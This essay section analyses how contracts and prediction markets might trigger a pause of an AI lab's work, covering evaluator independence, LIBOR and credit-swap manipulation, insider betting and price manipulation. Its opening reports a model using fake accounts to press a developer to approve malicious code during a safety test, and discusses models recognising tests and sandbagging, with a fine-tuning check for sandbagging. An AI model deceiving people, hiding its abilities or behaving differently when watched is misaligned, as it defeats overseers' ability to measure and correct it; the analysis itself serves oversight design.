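Experts can disagree about this even when they have studied the same models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. The Institute and Anthropic agreed that it was the most aggressive model they had tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because those models had noticed the test.

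That dispute was about behaviour, while T is about ability, which is harder to misjudge in this way. A model that recognises a test has an obvious reason to act politely, but it needs some further reason to underperform deliberately, which is called sandbagging. A model might learn to sandbag, without anyone at Lab A intending it, if its training data included news reports about T from which it could infer that completing 60 tasks would stop Lab A's work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists two related limitations: the company's models may have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes, and they may recognise tests more often than it believes.

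E could check for sandbagging by giving a copy of the model a little training on worked solutions to similar tasks. If the score rises far more than that much training should produce, the model was probably holding back. But E needs Lab A's permission and equipment to train a copy, and most customers and researchers don't get that access.

Ordinary test conditions, such as time limits, may matter as much. The redrafted T allows the model one attempt at each task but sets no time limit. Suppose the model completes 63 tasks with eight hours for each, and 55 with four. Lab A could argue for four hours on grounds of cost, perhaps sincerely. T should specify a time limit, computing budget and software tools at least as generous as those Lab A's own researchers use.

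### What the company lets evaluators read

Test scores don't show how much a model speeds up the company's own research, so evaluators also rely on internal records. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report in which the company judged the danger from automated research to be very low. Anthropic had cited an internal survey on how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, the way its questions were framed, and the counting of one missing answer as a negative. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. A contract on whether METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion would have settled yes, even though METR found the company's case inadequate.

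METR's October review of the August report covers a different danger, that Anthropic's models might pursue harmful aims of their own. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the internal version of that report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Anthropic had the right to block or redact the review but did neither.

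A disagreement in November was closer to the subject of T. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for the automation of AI research since its previous report. A contract on whether the models had crossed the threshold would have been extremely hard to settle.

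The public could not have settled it by reading the evidence, either. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) the same day, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern that supporters of a pause might share. But a token holder or an arbitrator would have had to accept METR's judgement, and METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

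The redrafted T avoids most of this by asking only for a score on a fixed test. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) gives a reason to accept that limit. It argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify. If E had to certify that a model was "safe", Lab A could dispute the method as well as the result.

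### An evaluator that has to be invited back

METR has described how its dependence on AI companies affected the *Frontier Risk Report*. Any of the four companies could have withdrawn without the public learning of it, up until it approved the use of its information. The companies could also redact non-public information, and METR mentioned redactions only when it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions. METR was selective about which redactions it contested because it needed good relations with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment.

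None of these choices was corrupt, and METR stands by its conclusions. But a similar habit of caution could decide the result for T. If E's staff disagreed about whether the model had completed the sixtieth task, they would know which answer Lab A preferred and that they would need its cooperation next year.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too closely tied to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, who generally couldn't audit people they had lived with or dated. He also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR.

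Anthropic accepts that independence matters. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and should not own shares in the company they evaluate. In October, Anthropic announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what the team's six evaluators publish. But *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

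This is an improvement on a review that the company could block, and it answers part of Gyges's criticism, but not the part about revocable access. E needs a legal right to enter Lab A until after the contract ends, and funding that the company can't reduce. Someone other than Lab A should also decide what E must redact, and no redaction should cover the score.

Evaluators also depend on employees to tell them what the documents leave out. Suppose a researcher at Lab A tells E that a better version of the model exists, and the company then fires her, saying she broke its confidentiality rules. She says it fired her for embarrassing the company.

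E may have no way to tell who is right. Either way, her colleagues might hesitate to tell E anything else. Lab A could get the same effect by dismissing somebody for a genuine breach just before a test. T's rules should say which information employees may give E, so that they don't have to guess, and the law should protect them when they give it.

### When banks reported the rate they were betting on

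Banks had a similar conflict of interest for decades. LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was an estimate of the interest large banks paid to borrow from one another. At least $300 trillion of loans and other contracts depended on it. Each morning, a panel of banks reported the rate they thought they could borrow at. With 16 banks, the calculation dropped the four highest and four lowest figures and averaged the other eight.

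The same banks held contracts whose value depended on the result. In 2012 regulators fined Barclays about £290 million after finding that between 2005 and 2009 its traders had repeatedly asked the colleagues who reported its rates to submit figures that would help their bets. Some traders also coordinated with other banks.

Dropping the extremes did not stop a single bank from moving the average. Suppose 16 banks report 5.00%, 5.01% and so on up to 5.15%. The middle eight average 5.075%. If the bank at 5.11% reports 4.90% instead, the calculation discards its figure, but 5.03% replaces 5.11% in the middle group and the average falls to 5.065%. On $10 billion of contracts that pay three months' interest, that hundredth of a percentage point is worth $250,000.

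During the financial crisis, Barclays managers also told staff to report falsely low rates because a high rate made a bank look as though others were afraid to lend to it. The benefit to the bank's reputation was an outside gain, like Lab A's $2 billion, because it didn't depend on bets.

Some of the criminal cases later failed. In 2022 an American appeals court overturned the convictions of two former Deutsche Bank traders because prosecutors had not proved that the reported rates were false. A bank could plausibly borrow at any of several rates. Britain's Supreme Court quashed two other convictions in 2025 because judges had wrongly told juries that a rate influenced by trading interests could not be genuine. A signed statement from Lab A that its evidence is "accurate" could be just as hard to enforce. Lab A should instead certify facts that are plainly true or false, such as the model's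 fingerprint and the highest score in its own tests.

After the scandal, Britain made reporting to LIBOR a regulated activity and made knowingly false reports a crime. A new administrator replaced the bankers' trade association. Regulators eventually abandoned the method because banks no longer made enough of these loans to support honest estimates. The last panel, for dollar rates, closed in June 2023.

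The main American replacement, SOFR, is based on overnight loans secured by US government bonds. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York calculates it as the median rate on completed transactions, weighted by loan size. These transactions total more than $1 trillion a day, so a bank would now have to make a great many real loans at bad prices to shift the rate.

E can follow the same principle by using records of events instead of the company's opinions. To learn how much a model helps with research, E should prefer logs of what the model did over a survey of staff, the kind of evidence METR criticised. However, logs have a weakness that overnight loans don't, because a single company writes all of Lab A's logs, while thousands of unrelated firms borrow and lend money.

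### A default made to order

The market for credit default swaps has dealt with both judges and reporters who have a stake in the outcome. A credit default swap insures the buyer against a company's failure to pay its debts, in return for a regular premium. If the company defaults, the seller pays the buyer the difference between the face value of the debt and the price of the company's cheapest bonds.

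Since 2009, committees of up to ten dealers and five investment firms have ruled on whether a default has occurred. Their members may hold the swaps on which they rule. If fewer than 80% of the votes agree, the question goes to outside reviewers. The members are known institutions and the committees publish how each one voted, so their rulings are easier to police than UMA's token vote. The industry tolerates the members' conflict of interest partly because dealers understand the contracts and have a continuing business to protect.

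Even an honest committee can't help much if somebody arranges the event itself. In 2013 the Spanish gambling company Codere agreed to pay interest two days late in return for a loan from GSO, an investment firm owned by Blackstone. The delay counted as a default, and GSO collected roughly $15 million on its swaps.

GSO tried a larger version with Hovnanian, an American housebuilder. It held swaps covering about $330 million of the company's debt and offered the company cheap financing. In return, Hovnanian agreed to miss an interest payment of about $1 million on bonds held by one of its own subsidiaries, although it could afford to pay. Hovnanian also issued new bonds at an interest rate so low that they would trade cheaply, which would have increased the payout on the swaps.

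Solus, an investment firm that had sold such swaps, sued. In April 2018 the CFTC warned that arranged defaults might amount to market manipulation. Hovnanian missed the payment on 1 May as planned. GSO and Solus then settled, and Hovnanian paid before its 30-day grace period ended. The default never took effect, so the swaps didn't pay out.

In 2019 the industry's trade association, ISDA, changed the standard wording so that a missed payment counts as a default only if it results from, or leads to, a decline in the company's creditworthiness or financial condition. The change made an arranged default much harder to use, but it also required the committees to judge whether a missed payment meets that test, and firms with a stake in the outcome remained on the committees.

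A bettor is unlikely to buy Lab A's cooperation, because T's entire $20 million of open interest is 1% of what the pause would cost the company. A smaller AI company would be cheaper to pay off. Suppose it had run short of money and already planned to stop training new models for six months. A bettor with $10 million of yes contracts on the company's version of T could pay it $2 million to train a model on E's practice tasks until it completed 60 of the real ones. The model would pass, so the bettor would collect, and the pause would cost the company almost nothing.

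A condition modeled on ISDA's remedy would require a pass to reflect a general ability to do research. E would then have to judge how general the ability was, and Lab A would have another phrase to dispute. Secret tasks would address most of the problem without requiring E to make that judgment.

### Employees who bet on their own company

People inside AI companies already trade on what they know. In February 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information to bet on prediction markets. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that Unusual Whales, a financial data firm, flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 wallets on the release dates of GPT-5, the video generator Sora and other OpenAI products. In the 40 hours before OpenAI presented its web browser, traders used 13 new wallets to bet $309,486 on the launch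 date.

Some of the wallets may have belonged to people who had heard rumours or guessed well, so suspicious timing is not proof. The profits can also be small. The Information found four accounts that together made just over $13,000 on the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

A case at Google involved far more money. In May 2026 American prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a software engineer there, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. They say he made $1.2 million by betting on who would top Google's list of the most-searched people of 2025, according to Allyn (2026) in *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million*. He allegedly looked up the answer in confidential data and bet on the singer d4vd when other traders gave d4vd almost no chance. The CFTC brought a separate civil case. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A Google engineer is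 facing federal charges* that Spagnuolo staked $2.7 million across dozens of bets. Google says he used a tool open to all its employees, according to Axios' *Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case*. He did not enter a plea at his first court appearance.

Google compiled the list that settled those bets, so its employee was betting on what his own company would publish. Prosecutors accuse him of reading the list early but not of changing it.

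Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has argued for letting such people trade. He told Axios, in remarks quoted by Gizmodo, that the market gives them a financial incentive to reveal what they know. Other traders can then learn from their bets. Allyn reports that Discord users noticed Spagnuolo's large positions and told others to check his account before betting. If an engineer at Lab A knew in March that the model had scored 70 in a private test, her purchases could give the government months of warning.

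The OpenAI bets, which gave 40 hours' notice of a web browser, suggest that the warning might come much later. A regulator would gain almost nothing from 40 hours' notice of a dangerous capability. Investigators find late bets more easily, though, so earlier ones may have gone undetected. The law could also require Lab A to report its internal scores to E within a few days. That would give E better information than a price, unless the company concealed the results. An employee's bet might then be the only warning.

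The argument against insider trading is stronger for T than for a product launch, because some insiders can influence the answer. Suppose the model would complete 61 tasks, and the engineer who sets up the test buys 500,000 "no" contracts at 40 cents each. She then chooses a slightly slower computer, two tasks run out of time, and the score falls to 59. She makes $300,000, and her choice of computer looks like poor planning at worst.

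Lab A also gains, so her managers have little reason to investigate. If she had bet on yes and made the model look more capable, she would have been working against Lab A's $2 billion interest, and the company would probably have looked for the cause. Insider betting is therefore most dangerous when the employer benefits from the same outcome as the insider.

An employee could profit from a delay too. T stays open if E misses its deadline, so delay alone doesn't win a bet on T. But an offshore exchange could, without asking the government or E, list a separate contract on whether E will publish by 31 July. An engineer who controls the handover of the model could buy "no" and then delay the handover by taking a week off.

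Forbidding employees to trade would remove these profits, but many employees would still have an interest in the result because they own shares in the company. If a pause cut Lab A's share price by 5%, an engineer with $10 million of stock would lose $500,000, more than the bettor in the example made. E should therefore run the test on computers it controls, with settings that T's rules fix in advance, so nobody with shares or contracts can choose the slower machine. E should also watch the market. If anonymous accounts suddenly buy "no" in the week before the test, E has a good reason to check the model's fingerprint again.

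## Test whether the price can be moved

Contract T's price has no effect on Lab A, but contract H's price can start a pause. Contract H is on whether an AI-assisted incident will kill at least 1,000 people, and the pause starts if it trades above 5% for seven days. Lab A could therefore avoid the pause without a false settlement by buying "no" until the price fell to 5%. A rival could start a pause by buying "yes".

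### What one push costs

Few people might trade H, so suppose the exchange uses the automated market maker that Hanson designed for thinly traded contracts. It trades with anybody, and each purchase moves the price. The liquidity parameter, b, sets how much money it takes to move the price. The market maker uses a scoring rule that Chen, Kash and colleagues describe in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*. A trader who moves the price from p to q gains b × ln(q/p) if the event happens and b × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't, where ln is the natural logarithm and a negative result is a loss.

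Suppose b is $1 million, H trades at 10%, and 10% is the true risk. (Ignore for now that a pause would change the risk.) Lab A buys about 747,000 no shares, which pushes the price down to 5%. If the incident happens, the shares are worthless and Lab A loses everything it paid for them:

b × ln(0.10/0.05) = $693,000.

If the incident doesn't happen, Lab A makes a profit of b × ln(0.95/0.90), or $54,000. Its expected loss is therefore

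0.10 × $693,000 − 0.90 × $54,000 ≈ $21,000.

Nine times out of ten, Lab A would avoid the pause and also make money on the bet. If H had a year to run, Lab A would give up about $28,000 in interest on its $693,000, at 4%, which is more than the bet itself would cost it.

A larger b makes the price harder to move, but whoever sponsors the market maker must cover its losses. If H opens at 10% and the incident happens, the sponsor can lose up to b × ln(10), which is $2.3 million when b is $1 million. For Lab A's expected loss to match the $2 billion it would save, b would have to be about $97 billion, and the sponsor could lose up to $223 billion. So the protection for H has to come from other traders.

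### Why a manipulator may attract opponents

Lab A's push would give those traders a chance to profit. A trader who knew that 10% was right could restore the price by spending $54,000 on yes shares, and would expect to gain the $21,000 that Lab A expects to lose. If finding out the true risk costs $15,000 in research, that expected gain would more than cover it, whereas a trader couldn't earn the money back while the price was right.

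Hanson and Oprea (2009) model this argument mathematically in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*. Their manipulator wants both trading profits and a final price near a private target. The other traders don't know the target exactly. If they know its average, they allow for it, and that average doesn't affect the price. The more uncertain they are about the target, the more an informed trader can earn, so more traders become informed. As a result, the price can be more accurate on average than without a manipulator.

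In *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson accepts that a manipulator's purchase raises the price on a given day if everyone else's actions stay the same. He claims only that the known possibility of manipulation improves accuracy on average, and he adds that this isn't guaranteed, because the theory rests on assumptions.

For H, some of those assumptions hold better than others. Everyone would know that Lab A wants a low price, so traders could allow for that. But much of the best information about the risk is inside Lab A, and no outsider can buy it for $15,000. If Lab A sells heavily, traders would also struggle to tell whether it is manipulating the price or has test results showing that its model is harmless. A commenter on Hanson's post asks how an insider could prove that she isn't a manipulator. Lab A would benefit if traders mistook its manipulation for inside knowledge, because they would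 lower their own estimates and leave the price where Lab A had pushed it.

### Manipulators in the laboratory

Hanson, Oprea and David Porter tested price manipulation in a 2006 experiment. Participants traded a contract that would pay one of three amounts. Half of them knew one amount it wouldn't pay and the other half knew another, so together they had enough information to work out the payout. In some sessions, certain traders also earned a bonus that rose with the median price, which gave them a reason to push it up. The others knew which way the manipulators wanted the price to go and allowed for it, so the attempts failed.

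Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) argue in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* that such experiments made manipulation unattractive because manipulators bore their own trading losses and each would have preferred to leave the costly trades to the others. Neither reason would deter Lab A, which would keep the whole $2 billion and whose trading losses would be small by comparison.

Deck and colleagues therefore designed an experiment to favour the manipulator. Eight traders each received a private clue, right two times out of three, about whether a contract would pay 100 or nothing. If five of the eight clues pointed to 100, the chance that the contract would pay 100, given all the clues, was 80%. A separate group of forecasters watched the trading and invested according to what they thought it showed. The manipulator knew the right answer, held a third of all the cash, and earned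 money only when the forecasters invested in the wrong one.

Without a manipulator, the correlation between the average price and the best estimate was 0.69, or 0.59 when the traders had more cash. It was 0.02 in the session with manipulators, who took part in 16 of its 20 rounds, so the price no longer reflected what the traders knew. There was only one session of each kind, so an unusual group of traders could have affected the result, but the drop is very large.

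Deck and colleagues also found that the manipulators mainly distorted completed trades, while offers that nobody had accepted remained informative. A government could consider those offers as well as the price. But once the offers affected the decision, Lab A could post misleading ones and withdraw them before anyone accepted.

Lab A could afford far more than a third of the money in H, and it would care far more about the pause than about its bets. Its situation is therefore closer to this experiment than to the 2006 one.

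The possibility of manipulation can do damage even when nobody is manipulating the market. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, had eight people trade while four "managers" watched the prices and then voted on a policy. Each of three possible states of the world had one correct policy. Managers each gained 400 points if they chose the correct policy, lost 400 if they chose a wrong one, and gained 100 if they kept the status quo. In some rounds, two of the traders could earn 1,000 points if the managers chose a particular wrong policy.

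When nobody had a reason to manipulate, the policy with the highest price was the right one more than 90% of the time. With manipulators, this fell to 75% if everyone knew about them, and to 68% if the others knew only that there was an even chance of manipulation. Even at 68%, a manager who always chose the policy with the highest price would have averaged 144 points, more than the status quo would have earned. But the managers often ignored the price or voted against it, and earned less on average than if they had never looked at the market. When there were no manipulators but the managers suspected some, their distrust lost them 37% of what the right policies could have earned.

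An automatic trigger would prevent that second kind of loss, because no nervous official could dismiss a sound warning from H. It would also remove the official who might have noticed a false price.

### How long a push lasts in a real market

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) ran the largest test outside a laboratory, reported in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* They used 817 contracts on Manifold, a site where people then traded a currency they could donate to charity but not cash in. The researchers chose at random whether to raise each price by five percentage points, lower it by five, or leave it alone. Their trades were not based on any information, so an efficient market should have reversed the price changes.

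The trades opened a ten-point gap between the contracts pushed up and those pushed down. The gap was 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60, so other traders had undone only 44% of the push in two months. Each push cost the researchers about $2 at most.

Pushes to the price last partly because traders dislike risk. Rasooly and Rozzi simulated a market in which 11 people with different opinions each choose how much to bet. After a push from 50% to 55%, those who think the price is too high bet against it, but each stops well before risking everything, and the price goes only about 40% of the way back. If traders also treat the price as evidence and revise their opinions towards it, the price recovers even less.

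Contracts with at least the median number of traders recovered faster, losing 33% of the push in a week, compared with 17% for the rest. Contracts on questions that also appeared on Metaculus, a separate forecasting site, lost 47%, compared with 23% for other contracts, probably because traders could check the price against another estimate. The Metaculus difference could be due to chance, but it is a reason to publish an independent forecast of H's question beside its price.

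The effect persisted in a follow-up with 110 contracts traded in a currency that traders could exchange for dollars. The researchers moved each price by four points, at an average cost of $15.72 each. Other traders reversed much of this, but the prices the researchers had raised stayed above the ones they had lowered on all six days with complete data.

Manifold's contracts had 27 traders on average, and H would probably attract many more, which should help against manipulation. But Rasooly and Rozzi's model also predicts that a price push of a given size would last longer in a richer market, because it would cost more to reverse and traders would be more likely to attribute it to someone with information. Nobody has tested that prediction with a similar experiment.

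David Rothschild and Rajiv Sethi studied the last two weeks of trading in Intrade's market for the 2012 American presidential election, where Mitt Romney's odds were better than on competing exchanges. One trader had placed about a third of the money bet on Romney and lost close to $4 million. The pattern suggested manipulation, though the trader may have expected Romney to win or been hedging another risk. A $4 million loss would be 0.2% of what a pause would cost Lab A.

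### Seven days of trading back

H's trigger covers a week, so Lab A has to consider how often other traders will reverse its push. The table gives Lab A's costs if the true risk stays at 10% and b is $1 million. In every case, Lab A keeps the price at or below 5%, except just after other traders restore it.

| What other traders do in the week | They spend | Lab A spends | Lab A's expected loss |
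|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $693,000 | $21,000 |
| Undo a quarter of the push, as on Manifold | $17,000 | $1.1 million | $46,000 |
| Restore the price to 10% once a day | $378,000 | $4.9 million | $145,000 |
| Restore it every hour | $9.1 million | $116 million | $3.5 million |
| Restore it every minute | $545 million | $7 billion | $208 million |

If traders undid a quarter of the push, Lab A would push the price to 3.3% so that it drifted back up to 5% by the end of the week.

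Even if traders restored the price every minute, Lab A's expected loss would be smaller than its $2 billion gain. But they could make Lab A run out of cash, because it has to pay about $13 for each dollar they spend. If Lab A could commit $2 billion, the traders would need about $156 million to exhaust it.

Honest traders would still have to be willing to risk $156 million. A yes share bought at 5 cents is a good bet if the true risk is 10%, but the buyer loses her whole stake nine times out of ten. A trader as cautious as those in Rasooly and Rozzi's simulation would put about 5% of her wealth into it, so such traders would need at least $3 billion between them to supply $156 million. Buterin's condition, that honest traders must have more money than the manipulator, is therefore harder to meet than it sounds.

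If the trigger requires H to stay above 5% for seven straight days, Lab A need only push it below 5% briefly once a week to restart the count. Doing this for a year would have an expected cost of about $1.1 million. The government should instead combine prices taken at regular intervals through the week, so that a dip of a few minutes has little effect.

This would also filter out some honest overreactions. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) compares two 11-point jumps in Donald Trump's price on Polymarket in 2024. The jump after his debate with Joe Biden had shrunk to two points four hours later, while the jump after the attempt to assassinate him lasted.

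### A false alarm is cheaper

A rival who wanted to start a pause could move H more easily than Lab A could. Suppose the true risk is 2% and H trades at 2 cents. Yes shares are so cheap that raising the price to 5 cents takes $31,000, with an expected loss of $12,000. Someone who had shorted $250,000 of Lab A's stock would recover the loss if news of the pause lowered the stock price by 5%.

Other traders would have much less reason to intervene. To bring the price back to 2%, they would have to spend $916,000 on "no" shares and wait up to a year for an expected profit of $12,000. At 4% interest, they would earn three times as much by leaving the money in a bank. Hanson's suggestion that traders bet with bonds or index fund shares matters more here than anywhere else in H's design.

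The government should also use the median of the week's prices, not the average. If a rival pushed the price of H from 2% to 95% for five and a half hours before it fell back, the weekly average would still be above 5%. To raise the median above 5%, the rival would have to keep the price above that level for more than half the week.

### When the manipulator gets a refund

Conditional markets make manipulation even cheaper. The third design for Lab A's pause compares two versions of H, one void unless the pause happens and the other void if it does. Suppose they correctly trade at 10% without a pause and 6% with one. The pause looks worthwhile at these prices, so Lab A wants to move them until it looks useless.

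Lab A buys yes shares in the version with a pause until that also trades at 10%, which takes about $43,000. If the trades stood, it could expect to lose about $10,000. But if the purchases prevent the pause, the exchange refunds every trade in that version and Lab A loses nothing.

The refund also removes the reward that is supposed to attract opponents. A trader who knows that 6% is right could correct the price by spending $511,000 on "no" shares, but she would profit only if the pause went ahead. If she expects Lab A to win, she expects only a refund and has no reason to tie up her money, so Hanson and Oprea's argument doesn't apply.

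The crypto project MetaDAO already makes decisions by comparing two markets. *The Beauty of Futarchy* (Christopher, 2025) describes how traders receive PASS and FAIL tokens for each proposal, which takes effect automatically if PASS trades at least 3% higher on a time-weighted average. One proposal to destroy tokens passed this way even though the project's team opposed it. A supporter of a proposal can widen the gap by selling FAIL tokens at a low price. If the proposal passes, those tokens are worthless, so she has lost nothing by selling them for too little.

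Even people with no interest in the decision may have a reason to manipulate it. Chen and colleagues give the example of a manager choosing between two developers. The market gives A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but knows that A's chance is really 70%. If she only corrects A's price, the manager still hires B and the exchange cancels her trade on A. She does better by also pushing B's price below 70%. The manager then hires A, the worse developer, and she collects her profit on A while the exchange cancels her false trades on B.

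Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule can fix this in a market where the decision maker picks the option that looks best. Chen and colleagues extended the result to every decision rule that gives some option no chance of being chosen. Both results hold because no payment can depend on who was right about an option that nobody chooses, and Dynomight's proof relies on the same gap.

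### Pausing by lottery

Chen and colleagues also prove that the problem goes away if every option has some chance of being chosen. The decision maker usually follows the market but sometimes picks another option at random, and the exchange divides each payment by the chance of the option chosen. Suppose the government follows the market 99% of the time and does the opposite 1% of the time. If the market favours carrying on but the lottery produces a pause, trades in the version with a pause count 100 times over. A trader's expected payment on each version is then

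chance of the option × (ordinary payment ÷ chance of the option) = ordinary payment,

so she can't gain by steering the decision, and it pays her to be honest about both versions.

This restores the cost of Lab A's push, but only to $10,000. Chen and colleagues assume that traders gain nothing from the decision apart from their bets, whereas Lab A would gain $2 billion. The lottery could still help indirectly, because an honest trader who corrected the price could again expect to earn that $10,000. But her possible loss would also be 100 times as large. She would have to guarantee $51 million in case the government paused by chance and the incident happened anyway, and few people would do that for an expected $10,000.

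The same multiplication would apply to the sponsor, whose largest possible loss would rise from $2.8 million to $281 million if the version with a pause opened at 6%. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes insurance that would pass this risk to someone else, but the insurer would charge for it. Making the lottery rarer increases the sums. With a chance of one in 10,000, the sponsor could lose $28 billion.

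Chen and colleagues doubt that anyone would honour such a lottery. A manager who knows that one developer is faster will not hire the slower one because of a random draw. A government would find it even harder to obey the lottery, as with Hanson's dice. Traders would expect a minister to overrule any lottery that said to carry on despite alarming evidence, so they would treat the chance of carrying on as zero, which would bring back the original problem. If the lottery instead said to stop despite reassuring evidence, a court would have to tell Lab A that it had lost $2 billion because of a random draw.

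### A price that hides the danger

A single contract like H avoids the comparison between two versions, but it has a problem that honest traders can't correct. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (2010), by Philip Bond, Itay Goldstein and Edward Simpson Prescott, analyses this problem, with bank supervision as one example. If supervisors rescue a bank when its share price is low, investors who expect a rescue will pay more for the shares. That raises the price, so the supervisors can't tell a healthy bank from a troubled one that investors expect them to save.

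Suppose a pause would cut the risk of H's incident by three quarters. H is worth 3 cents if the risk without a pause is 3% and nobody expects a pause, but also if that risk is 12% and everyone expects one. A government can't tell from the price whether Lab A's work is fairly safe or four times as dangerous.

Bond and colleagues show that the supervisor's own information can resolve the ambiguity. If evaluator E's tests can distinguish a risk near 3% from one near 12%, the government can combine the results with the price and act correctly. The market therefore can't replace E, and it works best when the government already knows a good deal.

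An automatic trigger can't use E's results in this way. As in the earlier example, it would keep H near 5 cents, with traders unsure whether the pause will happen.

When the price is near the threshold, a very small change can decide the outcome. Lab A would need about $40,000 to move H from 5.1% to 4.9%. Even if the risk stayed at 12% because Lab A's work continued, its expected loss would be about $3,000. Other traders could profit by buying the shares back, but Lab A would only have to hold the price down by a fraction of a percentage point instead of five points.

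People may also react to the price without any legal trigger. Nechepurenko points out that public forecasts can become wrong by changing how people behave. If H rose to 12 cents, for example, Lab A might add safeguards, and the price would fall again.

The remedy suggested earlier, refunding all trades in H if there is a pause, would let the price reflect a 12% risk. But a rival who spent $31,000 to push the price from 2% to 5% would get all of it back as soon as the pause began.

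## Match safeguards to attacks and decide how far the market may bind

Refunding H's trades lets the price reflect the danger but makes a false alarm free. Most safeguards similarly stop one attack but leave room for another, or hinder honest people too.

| Attack | Safeguard | Cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying or bribing token votes | A review that confiscates deposits | Deposits stay locked during the review | Gains larger than the deposits |
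| Premature or false proposals | A list of approved proposers | Somebody must control the list | Challenges and votes by everyone else |
| Large bets that move a price | Limits on positions | Honest traders can correct prices less | Accounts in other people's names |
| Approaching known voters | Jurors drawn by lot | A court must vet and protect a pool of people | Bribes paid before the draw |
| False evidence that lasts for hours | A delay before the decision takes effect | Dangerous work continues, or harmless work stops | Threats during the wait |
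| Bets by insiders | Legal bans on trading | Identity checks and investigators | Anonymous trading abroad |

### Reverse the ruling as well as punishing the voters

In the design by Liu and colleagues, a reviewer can confiscate the deposits of people who voted for a false answer, but the answer stands. This lets the exchange pay the winners as soon as the vote is decided, while the voters' deposits stay locked for the review. Locked deposits can't safely support other contracts. Even if only bettors have a stake in T, T needs $30.8 million of the voters' $40 million in deposits. Until the lock ends, the other $9.2 million can cover contracts with a combined open interest of only about $6 million. That limit could be tolerable for 48 hours, but an investigation into bribery might take a month.

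For T, the reviewer should be able to reverse the ruling. The exchange would then have to hold the winnings until the review ended. At 4% interest, holding $20 million for 30 days would cost the traders only about $66,000. Lab A would gain nothing from buying the vote unless it could also sway the reviewer. If the reviewer could also rule whenever the voters failed to reach a result, Lab A couldn't block a pause by keeping votes away.

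All of this protection comes from letting the reviewer make the final decision. The token vote would then mainly keep routine disputes, such as those over answers proposed too early, from reaching the reviewer.

### Limit who may answer and how much they may bet

UMA's voters approved a list of permitted proposers for Polymarket in August 2025. Such a list should reduce careless proposals, but its effect is hard to measure. The number of disputes that reached token holders nearly tripled in the six months to April 2026, but trading on Polymarket and Kalshi together grew almost fivefold over roughly the same period, so disputes may have become rarer relative to trading. These figures all come from after the change, so they can't show how much of any improvement the list caused.

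A list of approved proposers would make a premature yes less likely for T, but it would not stop Lab A from challenging a correct yes or buying votes. A short list would also let Lab A pay everyone on it not to propose yes. T's rules should therefore always allow evaluator E to propose an answer.

Position limits are standard in other futures markets. In March 2026 the American regulator, the CFTC, asked the public whether event contracts need them, according to the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal (2026). If nobody could hold more than 100,000 contracts, Lab A would need eight accounts in different names to buy the roughly 747,000 "no" shares it needs to push H from 10% to 5%. A rival who wanted to raise H from 2% to 5% would need ten accounts.

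The same limit would apply to the trader who corrects the price. Without it, she could expect to gain $21,000 by returning H from 5% to 10%, enough to cover $15,000 of research. Limited to 100,000 shares, she could raise the price only to about 5.5%, and her expected gain would fall to about $4,800, so she would have no reason to do the research.

An exchange can't enforce a limit unless it knows who its customers are. Tupikova's *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026) reports that exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities from 29 January 2027. But people can trade anonymously on Polymarket's international exchange, which is essentially unregulated, according to NPR's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026). The company's head of investigations told NPR that her team had always been able to "potentially" identify who was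 behind the accounts in its cases. Even if an exchange knows who its customers are, Lab A could still spread its purchases among friendly investors who trade under their real names.

### Draw jurors by lot and wait for their answer

Instead of relying on token holders, a court could keep a pool of 100 vetted people and draw nine of them when somebody disputes T. Five votes would decide the dispute, and substitutes would replace anyone who didn't turn up, so nobody could block a result by staying away.

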